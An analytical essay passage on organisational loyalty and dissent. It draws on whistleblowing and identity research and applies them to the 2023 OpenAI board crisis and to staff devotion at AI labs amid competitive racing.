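*Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) used the same survey to study attachment to a small team instead of the whole organisation. It measured attachment by how strongly employees agreed that their work unit had a spirit of cooperation and teamwork. Among 2,901 employees who knew of wrongdoing, those in the least cohesive teams reported a wrongdoer on their own team 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the most cohesive teams. When the wrongdoer worked elsewhere in the government, reporting rose from 42 per cent in the least cohesive teams to 59 per cent in the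 most cohesive.

People in close teams protect their teammates but are more willing to report everyone else. Bergemann and Aven think they are more willing to report others because a whistleblower with supportive colleagues has less to fear from retaliation. Close teams may also be more suspicious of other teams.

Reporting a teammate might instead have destroyed the team spirit. To reduce this problem, Bergemann and Aven repeated the analysis without whistleblowers who had met with a hostile reaction or received credit from managers, and again for whistleblowers who had stayed anonymous. The pattern remained, and it also appeared in an experiment in which 294 people read about a friendly or an unfriendly team and said whether they would report a member of that team or someone outside it.

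Niebuhr thought that adequate criticism of a nation had to come from a group standing partly outside it. These results suggest that a close team within an organisation can serve as such a group. Accountants who trust one another may be better able to challenge the sales department than an accountant who works alone.

However, the wrongdoer is sometimes on the team. Bergemann and Aven cite research on police officers who concealed their colleagues' brutality. A detainee with a broken arm is an outsider, and the officers who know how it happened often work the same shift as the colleague who did it.

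### Packer on loyal dissent

In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), the psychologist Dominic Packer argued that strong attachment to a group can itself lead members to speak up. He distinguished dissent, in which members challenge one of the group's norms to change it, from disengagement, in which they distance themselves from the group. His model predicts that strongly identified members will challenge a norm that conflicts with another standard they care about, particularly if they think the norm is harming the group. Like Hirschman, he thought that members who care less about the group have less reason to make the effort.

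Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, tested the model in four studies. In one, people recalled disagreements they had within their groups, and the strongly identified members said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In two experiments, strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals.

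Other studies have found similar conditions. In *To dissent and protect*, Republicans who disagreed with the usual view in their party were more willing to say so if they identified strongly with the party, but only when that view made them fear for the party's future. In *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions*, strong identifiers were more willing to dissent than weak ones when experimenters had led participants to think abstractly, which tends to favour long-term goals.

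The members who cared most about the group could criticise it without first becoming less attached to it, which is good evidence against the idea that devotion destroys people's critical attitude.

Even when loyal members criticise their organisation, their criticism may not help outsiders. Suppose an engineer at a car company discovers that its software understates how much its diesel engines pollute. If she is devoted to the company, she may warn the directors that a scandal would cost billions. But this argument is weaker if regulators are unlikely to find out, and the directors could respond by hiding the software better. Her devotion helps the people breathing the fumes only as long as harming them is bad for the company.

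In Packer's model she could still object, because standards other than fear for the group's future can also conflict with a norm. She might value honesty for its own sake. She might also think the company exists to make cars honestly, so cheating would damage it even if nobody found out. Von Trott seems to have thought about Germany this way when he joined the opposition to Hitler.

Some research suggests that people can widen the group they have in mind. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between two loyalties, rather than between loyalty and fairness. They found that how abstractly people think about a situation affects whether they blow the whistle, and suggest that reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to may make whistleblowing easier. Waytz and colleagues made a similar suggestion, borrowing the philosopher Richard Rorty's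 phrase "larger loyalty" for an allegiance to society as a whole.

The most useful experiment would present members with a practice that harms outsiders and clearly benefits the group. If strongly identified members objected only when told that the practice would also hurt the group, Packer's findings and Niebuhr's argument would both be right.

### People who would die for the group

Most participants in these studies had an ordinary attachment to their groups, while Niebuhr's soldiers gave much more to theirs. The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues study a stronger attachment called identity fusion, a feeling of being one with the group. They measure it with pictures of two circles, a small one for the person and a large one for the group. Fused people choose the picture in which the small circle lies entirely inside the large one.

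In some experiments, Spaniards imagined a runaway trolley that was about to kill several of their countrymen. Those who were fused with Spain were much more likely than others to say they would jump in front of it. Participants risked nothing by saying this, so their answers are a poor guide to how many would jump. The answers do suggest that people fused with a group at least think of themselves as willing to make an extreme sacrifice for it.

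Swann holds that fused people keep a strong sense of personal agency and regard what they do for the group as their own choice, whereas Koestler believed that devoted members surrendered their individuality. If Swann is right, a person can be ready to die for a group and still think for herself. But she may do so only to find better ways of helping the group win. Even if she would jump in front of a trolley for the group, she might not tell her commander to stop shelling a village.

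### When the cause is good

Charities should be good examples for Niebuhr's critics, because their stated purpose is usually to benefit outsiders. The researcher Isabel de Bruin Cardoso had advised UN bodies and charities on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. In *The NGO Halo effect*, she recalls noticing that their formal safeguards did not always work. She began to suspect that this was partly because people believed in their organisation's goodness.

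She calls this the "NGO halo effect", after non-governmental organisations. *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* (2024), which she wrote with Muel Kaptein and Lucas Meijs, describes how staff can come to glorify the charity's mission, its values and its people, with different results:

- Glorifying the mission can lead to moral justification, in which the end excuses the means. An aid worker might invent figures in a report to a donor because the money will feed children.
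- Glorifying the charity's values can lead to moral superiority, in which staff put them above the law or other people's norms. A director might ignore local employment rules because she trusts her own sense of fairness more.
- Glorifying the people can lead to moral naivety, in which nobody checks on them. A manager might not ask about a volunteer's past because only kind people apply for such work.

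De Bruin Cardoso and her colleagues interviewed 34 staff and volunteers, who described 151 cases of unethical behaviour. *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) attributes 22 per cent of the cases to moral justification, 25 per cent to moral superiority and 45 per cent to moral naivety. Some interviewees called their colleagues "heroes" and "angels".

Niebuhr's theory fits moral justification best, but moral naivety was twice as common. It never occurred to the manager who does not check on a volunteer that there was anything to judge, so her zeal has not overcome her judgment. Making her more critical of the charity's policies might not help, since the policies may be excellent.

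The interviews do not show that the halo was the main cause of these cases. The researchers sorted the cases using their own theory, and a different team might have blamed many of them on overwork, lack of money or a founder nobody could dismiss. The interviews did not include a comparison of charities with businesses, where staff also fail to check on people they like.

de Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025), in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, then developed a questionnaire to measure the halo. In two studies with 804 people in total, those who glorified their charity more also reported more unethical behaviour. This is still a correlation, and it could partly run the other way. Someone who has covered up a theft at a charity may feel better about it if she tells herself how much good the charity does.

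These results need not contradict those from the federal employees, among whom concern for others was associated with more reporting, because caring about the people an organisation serves is different from believing that the organisation is good. A doctor who joins a famine charity because she cares about hungry people has a reason to report a manager who sells the food. But she may hide the theft from donors if she thinks only the charity can help them.

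## Did devotion, money or fear produce the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023?

In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. They accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, which the directors thought they were serving by dismissing Altman.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to attract investment and gave employees a stake in it, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors owed their duty to the mission, so in effect a handful of people represented everyone outside the company. They could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was not serving the mission. Tasha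 McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had seen this structure as designed to resist pressure from investors, Piedmont Exedra reported.

### Five days in November

For at least a year, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been considering removing Altman. He described the preparations in an October 2025 deposition for co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

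On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who voted him out were Sutskever, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he quit the company. Murati became interim chief executive.

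According to Sutskever, the directors spent part of that weekend discussing a merger with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI leaders. Anthropic's executives would have taken over. Sutskever opposed the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it. Anthropic saw practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

On Sunday Altman reappeared at the office. The board rebuffed him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night the board defended the dismissal in a memo to staff about Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency", excerpted in Gulf News' *Reports said as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them.

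The staff letter came out on Monday, and Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. OODA Loop reported 505 signatures, at a time when some outlets put the staff at about 700. Others later reported 738 out of 770, and by the end of the day 747 had signed, or 97 per cent. The Irish Times reported that the directors were prepared to find out whether the staff would leave. But investors were looking into legal action, and some were considering writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the board, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

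Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him.

### What the staff wrote

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter in full. The employees begin with pride, calling OpenAI the world's leading AI company, taking credit for the best models, and describing "the company we work for and cherish" as stronger than ever. Niebuhr would probably have seen some vicarious selfishness in this pride. They then say the board "undermined our mission and company".

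The word "mission" appears four times in the letter. Once the employees are quoting the board, and the other three times they mention the mission together with the company or its staff. They mention the public once, at the end of a list that includes stakeholders and employees, and never mention humanity. This may not mean much, since people write quickly in a crisis and everyone at OpenAI knew what the mission was. But the employees treated damage to the company as damage to the mission without giving a reason.

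The employees demanded that all the directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. They suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman, for the two seats. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and two sentences later that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands.

The signers' demands would have given employees a large say in choosing their next supervisors, though they did not ask to abolish the board's control of the company. Altman also had conditions. California Insider reports that Musk's lawyer later questioned him about these, including the removal of the old board and the vetting of a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive.

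The threat to join Microsoft fits badly with the appeal to the mission. Microsoft has no nonprofit board above it, and its directors answer to shareholders. If the staff had left for Microsoft, they would have taken with them the knowledge of how to build OpenAI's models, and the nonprofit would have controlled very little. A signer could be sincere about both the mission and the threat only by believing that the team would continue the mission at Microsoft. Brockman apparently believed this, since he announced his move there with the words "The mission continues".

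### Could OpenAI's destruction serve its mission?

Most strikingly, the employees accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They did not argue against this claim, evidently because they saw no need to.

Sutskever said in his deposition that the executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put this even more directly than the letter did. Toner defended the remark that December, saying that the board had dismissed Altman to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, that the mission came first, and that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission" (Robison, *One of the two female OpenAI board members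 replaced*, 2023).

Toner was clearly right about the principle. A lab might discover that it could not control what it was building, or that a more careful competitor was about to finish first. OpenAI allowed for the second case in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI before it did. In making that promise, OpenAI accepted that its mission could succeed without the company.

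Sutskever also said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me." So he and Toner disagreed about whether November 2023 was such a case.

On that narrower question the executives had a good argument. If OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers would have taken what they knew to Microsoft or another competitor and continued the same work there, outside the OpenAI board's control. Toner's best reply is that a board which gives way whenever the staff threaten to leave can never remove a popular chief executive, however badly he behaves. Its control would then do little for humanity, and a director might reasonably risk the company to preserve the board's power to remove him.

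The proposed merger with Anthropic is a better test of what Sutskever was loyal to. It would have kept the work in a lab with a stated commitment to safety, but under other leaders. Someone loyal only to the mission would have asked whether those leaders would serve it better. When a lawyer asked Sutskever two years later why he had opposed the merger, he answered, "I just didn't want to." He may have had reasons he chose not to give, but the answer sounds like attachment to OpenAI itself.

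Most of the signers could not have considered any of this. They knew Toner's remark only second-hand, from executives who had been arguing with her, and the letter quotes just six words of it.

### What each motive predicts

Devotion, money, fear and reasonable anger at the board could each have produced a long list of signatures. They lead to different predictions, at least in principle:

| Main motive | What to expect |
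| --- | --- |
| Devotion to OpenAI or its mission | People sign even if they distrust Altman or have little money at stake |
| Money | People with valuable shares are keenest, and people without shares are less interested |
| Fear and conformity | Far fewer people would sign in a secret ballot |
| Protest at the board's conduct | Support falls once the board offers evidence or an inquiry |

Nobody held a secret ballot, and the published counts do not separate employees by the value of their shares. The remaining evidence is mostly testimony, along with what the staff knew and when.

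### Signers who did not trust Altman

Much of the testimony comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. According to Fortune (2026), he asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after three weeks, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims without deciding whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

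The most useful witness on the letter was Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI because of its mission. Sarkariforms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article, reports her testimony that she signed only because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She understood at the time that his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating.

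Campbell therefore signed the letter threatening a move to Microsoft in order to prevent that move. Her reasoning was sound if she was right that the company would otherwise collapse. She was probably more loyal to the stated purpose than to the company or its leader, but someone loyal only to the company would also have signed. The chemist who protects her employer because only it can cure a disease is in the same position. OpenAI later dissolved both of its long-term safety teams, including Campbell's, and she left.

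Murati's case is more surprising, because she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. She testified that he created chaos, sometimes deceived her, and told different people opposite things. Yet Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". ifeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that she told a conference in June 2026 that the company would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly. It also gives Toner's less flattering view that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that she was the one who would decide it.

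Sutskever gave the same reason as Murati. He testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In his 2023 apology, he wrote that he loved everything he and his colleagues had built together.

None of the three signed out of faith in Altman, and two of them had accused him of dishonesty. They judged him harshly but helped to restore him because they believed the company needed him. Devotion did not destroy their critical attitude, although Niebuhr expected it to. Their behavior supports the version of Niebuhr's argument in which devotion keeps people from acting on their judgment.

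But these are three people out of 747, and two of them were senior executives. All three gave their reasons more than two years later, when wanting to save the company was more respectable than wanting to protect the value of their shares. Musk's lawyers also had reason to call former employees who doubted Altman. People who had signed out of devotion to him, or for money, were less useful as witnesses to either side.

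### The share sale

When the board dismissed Altman, employees were about to make a lot of money by selling their shares. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had led an offer to buy them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to end at the beginning of December, but employees had not yet been paid, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises what current and former employees told Business Insider afterwards. Salaries typically started at $300,000, and employees also received shares worth about $2 million over four years. One employee did not think Altman was the best chief executive, but said millions of dollars were at stake. Others said the threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff.

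Suppose an engineer had worked at OpenAI for two years and earned half of that package, or $1 million in shares. If Altman came back, she could sell some of them within weeks. If he did not, they might become worthless. She would lose nothing by signing unless the board let the staff leave, and even then Microsoft had promised to match her pay, though only verbally. A completely selfish engineer would sign and hope everyone else did too.

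Money therefore explains the number of signatures very well. It also explains why people who did not admire Altman wanted him back, because the investors wanted his return. Long-serving employees with a great deal of money at stake reportedly drafted the letter, as one would expect if money were the main motive.

The staff's bluff about moving to Microsoft is weaker evidence of greed than it seems, because people who love a company also do not want to leave it. One employee called Microsoft the slowest of the big technology companies, which may be a complaint about losing the work rather than the money.

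Sutskever said under oath that he had not worried about losing his shares. But he is not a disinterested witness. In the same deposition he acknowledged that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. On his lawyer's instructions, he would not say how much the shares were worth.

The share sale's influence would be easier to judge if a similar lab had lost its chief executive in the same way with no sale pending. If 97 per cent of that lab's staff had also threatened to leave, money would look much less important.

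### Pressure to sign

In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner gave two reasons why the employees had supported Altman. They thought OpenAI would collapse unless he returned with a new board under his control. Many people were also afraid to oppose him because, she said, he had a long history of retaliating against critics.

Toner had lost her seat on the board in the affair, so she had reason to doubt that the staff had freely preferred Altman. But other people also described pressure. Some employees told Business Insider that they felt pushed to sign. The Irish Times reported that Sutskever's colleagues pressed him over the weekend to change sides. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." This is hearsay, and angry calls from two men who had just lost their positions are not necessarily threats.

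Taylor, by then chairman of the board, replied to Toner that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return. This does not answer her, because frightened employees would also have asked for it in such numbers.

The order of the signatures suggests that fear of standing out explains the last 242 better than the first 505. When 505 of the 770 employees had signed, someone who held back was one of 265. By Monday night such a person was one of 23, and Altman's allies could easily have learned all their names. But some of the late signers may have signed late only because they were asleep that morning.

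How OpenAI treated the 23 would help show whether the fear was justified, but there seems to be no reliable public account of it. Some of them may have been ill or on holiday. In any case, an employee deciding on Monday afternoon could only guess what Altman would do if he won.

The first signers had more reason to fear the board, which was still legally in charge. Employees on work visas took the greatest risk, since they could have lost the right to stay in the United States if they lost their jobs. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and specifically included people on visas. Other competitors were also recruiting, so by Monday resigning from OpenAI carried unusually little risk.

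People can conform without fear. An employee who thinks the board may be right and cares only about the mission should stay if she expects 50 colleagues to leave, because the company and its board will survive. If she expects 700 to leave, staying won't save anything, and signing may at least persuade the board to give way. She signs because she expects the others to, and once she has signed, the next person expects it too. The executives predicted that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and the staff made that prediction much more credible by threatening to leave.

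Sutskever's signature must have been especially persuasive because he had voted to dismiss Altman. An employee who had never met Toner could sensibly conclude from his reversal that the case against Altman was weak.

Fear and devotion can also exist in the same workplace. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026) that the company's mission had been central to their lives and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

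### The case against the board

The staff had good reason to be angry, whatever else moved them. The board had removed the chief executive without warning and would not say what he had done. They complained in the letter that the board had never provided written evidence, despite many requests. Murati, whom the board had put in charge, pressed it for a fuller justification. Even Shear, whom the board chose to replace her, promised to investigate a process that had "seriously damaged our trust", PYMNTS reported.

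Sutskever later made some of the same criticisms. He said the process had been rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had taken Murati's word for several accusations without checking them with the people involved, because it had not occurred to him to ask. He also seems not to have known the employees very well, since he had expected them not to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal.

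Toner's testimony at the trial helps explain the board's silence. She described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause for the dismissal. A pattern is hard to explain in a press release, particularly when most of the evidence comes from an executive who has to go on working with everyone involved. But the directors had discussed the dismissal for weeks and could have prepared a short account for the staff. Without one, employees who respected the board's authority could not tell whether it was using that authority well.

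Two of the signers did know more. The letter complained of missing written evidence, but Sutskever had written a 52-page memo of it, and Murati had supplied most of the screenshots. The complaint may have been literally true, since the board had not shown the memo to staff. Still, many employees might have hesitated to sign if they had known that the chief scientist and the chief technology officer had produced the case against Altman.

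Anger at the process does not fully explain the staff's demands. They could have demanded the evidence, or an independent inquiry with Altman suspended until it finished. Instead, they demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman return first. People signed on Monday despite Shear's promise of an investigation. They may have thought that an inquiry under the board's own appointee would be worthless, or that the company would collapse before it finished.

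The letter was an extremely successful example of employees speaking up. Hirschman thought that managers listen to complaints when people may leave, and here nearly everyone threatened to leave at once. The letter also fits Packer's finding that strongly attached members dissent when they think someone is harming the group. The employees who signed out of attachment to OpenAI were criticising the board on OpenAI's behalf, and said much less on behalf of outsiders.

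### How far the case fits Niebuhr

Niebuhr was writing about nations, not employers, so applying his theory to the letter is an interpretation. A former OpenAI employee came close to his argument in a declaration for Musk's lawsuit, quoted by Fortune (2025), saying he had come to believe that the company's stated purpose had always been "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public". OpenAI said in response to the filing that its nonprofit was not going anywhere and that its mission would remain the same. The accusation is more cynical than Niebuhr's theory, which does not require anyone to be lying. A leader and his staff can all sincerely believe that what is good for the company is good for humanity.

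Altman may well have believed it. He testified that he came back because he "cared about the mission and the people". He doubted that anyone would get another chance to build a lab with such a purpose and structure.

The case fits Niebuhr's account least well on sacrifice. Unlike his soldiers, OpenAI's employees risked only some shares and a few anxious weeks, with other well-paid jobs waiting, and in the end they did not give up even that. Altman's dismissal threatened their fortunes, and signing the letter helped to protect those fortunes. Some may have been ready to sacrifice a great deal, but the board gave way before this was tested. The letter resembles Lloyd George's speech about Agadir in that a threat to make sacrifices worked without anyone having to make them.

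The case fits Niebuhr's account better on the loss of restraint. He expected devoted members to fail to restrain their group. The OpenAI board's task was to put humanity's interests ahead of the company's, and the staff went further than Niebuhr expected by helping to remove most of the directors who had tried to exercise control.

It is harder to say whether outsiders lost anything. Toner said that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, and that the directors had no wish to slow down OpenAI's work. But a board cannot supervise safety if it cannot believe its chief executive. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review by an internal safety board. Altman testified that he was honest and had not been trying to deceive the directors. Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience of safety than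 those they replaced.

Outsiders might also have been worse off if the board had held out. They would have had no nonprofit board to represent them at all if the staff had then gone to Microsoft. But if the staff had been bluffing and had stayed, outsiders would have had a board that had shown it could dismiss a powerful chief executive. The harm therefore depends on how many people would have left, which nobody knows.

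Money and the expectation that everyone else would sign are probably enough to explain why nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed. Devotion to the company or its mission seems to have mattered most among a few prominent signers, whose support made OpenAI's collapse look likely and the letter look reasonable. The staff probably had power over the board because OpenAI could not replace them, not because they were unselfish. A workforce that cared only about its shares could have made the same threat.

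## Does devotion to the mission strengthen an AI lab or restrain it?

In the summer of 2025 Meta offered some of OpenAI's researchers enormous sums to switch companies. Altman responded in a memo to his research staff, which *Wired* published. He predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and said he thought the way Meta was hiring would damage its culture. He also said that OpenAI was reviewing pay for the whole research department, and that OpenAI's shares had much more room to rise than Meta's.

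Altman evidently did not want to rely on devotion to the mission alone. Several researchers left for Meta, but most stayed. Those who stayed had both the mission and valuable shares as reasons to stay, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

### What a lab gains from believers

A lab gains from its staff's devotion when they accept less pay than they could get elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 researchers each turn down an offer worth $300,000 a year more than their current pay. Their sacrifice saves the lab $300 million a year compared with matching those offers, and its managers decide how to spend the money, for example on computer chips.

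It is unclear how many people do this. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's new hires stayed for at least two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Anthropic's figure fits Altman's theory, but OpenAI had one of the best-known missions in the industry and kept only slightly more of its new hires than Meta did.

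Devotion to a mission can also draw people out of a lab. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, reports that Anthropic kept attracting OpenAI's alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead. Researchers who move because they think another lab is safer may be as devoted as the colleagues they leave behind, but their new employer gets the benefit.

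Employees who believe in the mission may help a lab in ways its wage bill doesn't reflect. Respected safety researchers make the lab look more trustworthy to regulators and new recruits, even when managers overrule them. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports an OpenAI investor's view that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If the investor is right, labs keep devoted researchers partly by changing their policies.

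Devotion has at least not prevented commercial success. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times its revenue a year earlier, according to its securities filing of 2 November. But customers pay for a model that writes good code regardless of what its makers believe, so the growth is weak evidence that devotion helped. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Commitments that large will make it hard for the company to slow down, however conscientious its staff are.

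### Wealth that staff have promised to give away

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the company's founders had all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match their donations.

These pledges count against Niebuhr's view that mankind is too vague to inspire devotion, since much of the money should go to people who have nothing to do with Anthropic. It is less clear how much the founders are sacrificing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that the company might be worth almost $2 trillion when it went public. A founder who owned 1 per cent of it would have almost $20 billion, and would still have almost $4 billion after giving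 away 80 per cent.

The pledges could also make generous employees less willing to slow the company down. Suppose an engineer has $10 million in shares, has pledged half to a malaria charity, and is deciding whether to argue for delaying a model by six months. The delay would lower the share price by a fifth, which would cost the charity $1 million. If the charity saves a life for every $5,000, she has to weigh 200 lives against a reduction in risk that nobody can measure. A colleague who plans to spend the money on himself has the same financial reason to oppose the delay, but he is more likely to be embarrassed by that reason.

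There is no good evidence that Anthropic's staff reason like this engineer. A pledge might even make resigning easier for people who never meant to keep the money. Still, the example shows how Niebuhr's paradox could arise even among people whose generosity extends well beyond their own company.

### Racing to build what one fears

Critics of the labs suspect that devoted staff can justify each new step as the responsible one. One of these critics, Jacob Coxon, spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, saying neither company was acting responsibly.

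According to Nolan, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. So he accused OpenAI's staff of failing to judge and Anthropic's of failing to act on their judgment. Niebuhr did not distinguish between these two failures. This is one man's impression of two large workforces, but he is one of the few people who have worked on training at both.

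Two of his colleagues then agreed with much of what he had said, but stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

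Despite their devotion, these people could still judge their own industry. They told the public that it might cause human extinction, shortly before their employer hoped to sell shares. But they kept working there, and the reasoning Coxon attributed to Anthropic can justify almost anything. If somebody is bound to build superintelligence, and one's own lab is the most careful, then whatever keeps that lab in front looks responsible.

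Two labs can both reason this way. Suppose each could spend two months testing a model for dangerous behaviour, but expects the other to skip the tests. Both skip them, neither gets ahead of the other, and the public gets two untested models. The labs are in much the same position as the devoted players in the game with only a harmful pool.

A lab could limit this reasoning by promising to stop at some point even if its rivals did not. Anthropic made such commitments but dropped them in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision when it organised a statement in November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement also accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

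The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing. Most had no job at Anthropic to lose, which makes their signatures weaker evidence of conviction than an employee's would be, but also means they had no personal reason to excuse the company.

### The case for working inside a lab

Those who join or stay can accept much of this criticism and still think their choice is right. If the most careful people left, the work would go on without them. Safety researchers need access to the most capable models, which only a few companies have. A careful lab near the front can also set standards that its rivals feel obliged to match.

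Some evidence supports the last point. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own employees have. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Such a promise from a lab far behind the leaders would have drawn little notice.

Insiders also seem able to steer a company. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

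They had leverage because the best researchers are very hard to replace, and competition for them had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher who cared only about money would have had the same leverage but would have used it to ask for more money, so devotion to the mission affects what researchers demand.

But the employees may be claiming too much credit. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and had decided to shape rules they could no longer prevent.

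The argument for staying has no clear stopping point. Like the Vietnam-era officials Hirschman described, a researcher can always believe that her institution would be worse without her. She could make this belief easier to test by writing down, on the day she joined, what the lab would have to do for her to leave. If her replacement would be nearly as careful, her presence achieves less than she thinks, but her resignation would also achieve less.

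### Former employees hold OpenAI to its word

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned and refused to sign the company's exit papers, which required departing employees never to criticise OpenAI. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Few people at any lab have risked more for the sake of outsiders. He expected to lose his shares, and he gained only the freedom to speak. *Vox* published the terms that May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. The company said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the promise. The release was a measurable change, but it took a damaging news story as well as one man's refusal.

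In June Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that laws protecting whistleblowers mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked the labs to abandon agreements forbidding criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks, and tolerate public warnings if nothing else worked.

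A California law signed in September 2025 protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter helped bring the problem to public attention, but lawmakers, advocacy groups and other whistleblowers also pressed for protection.

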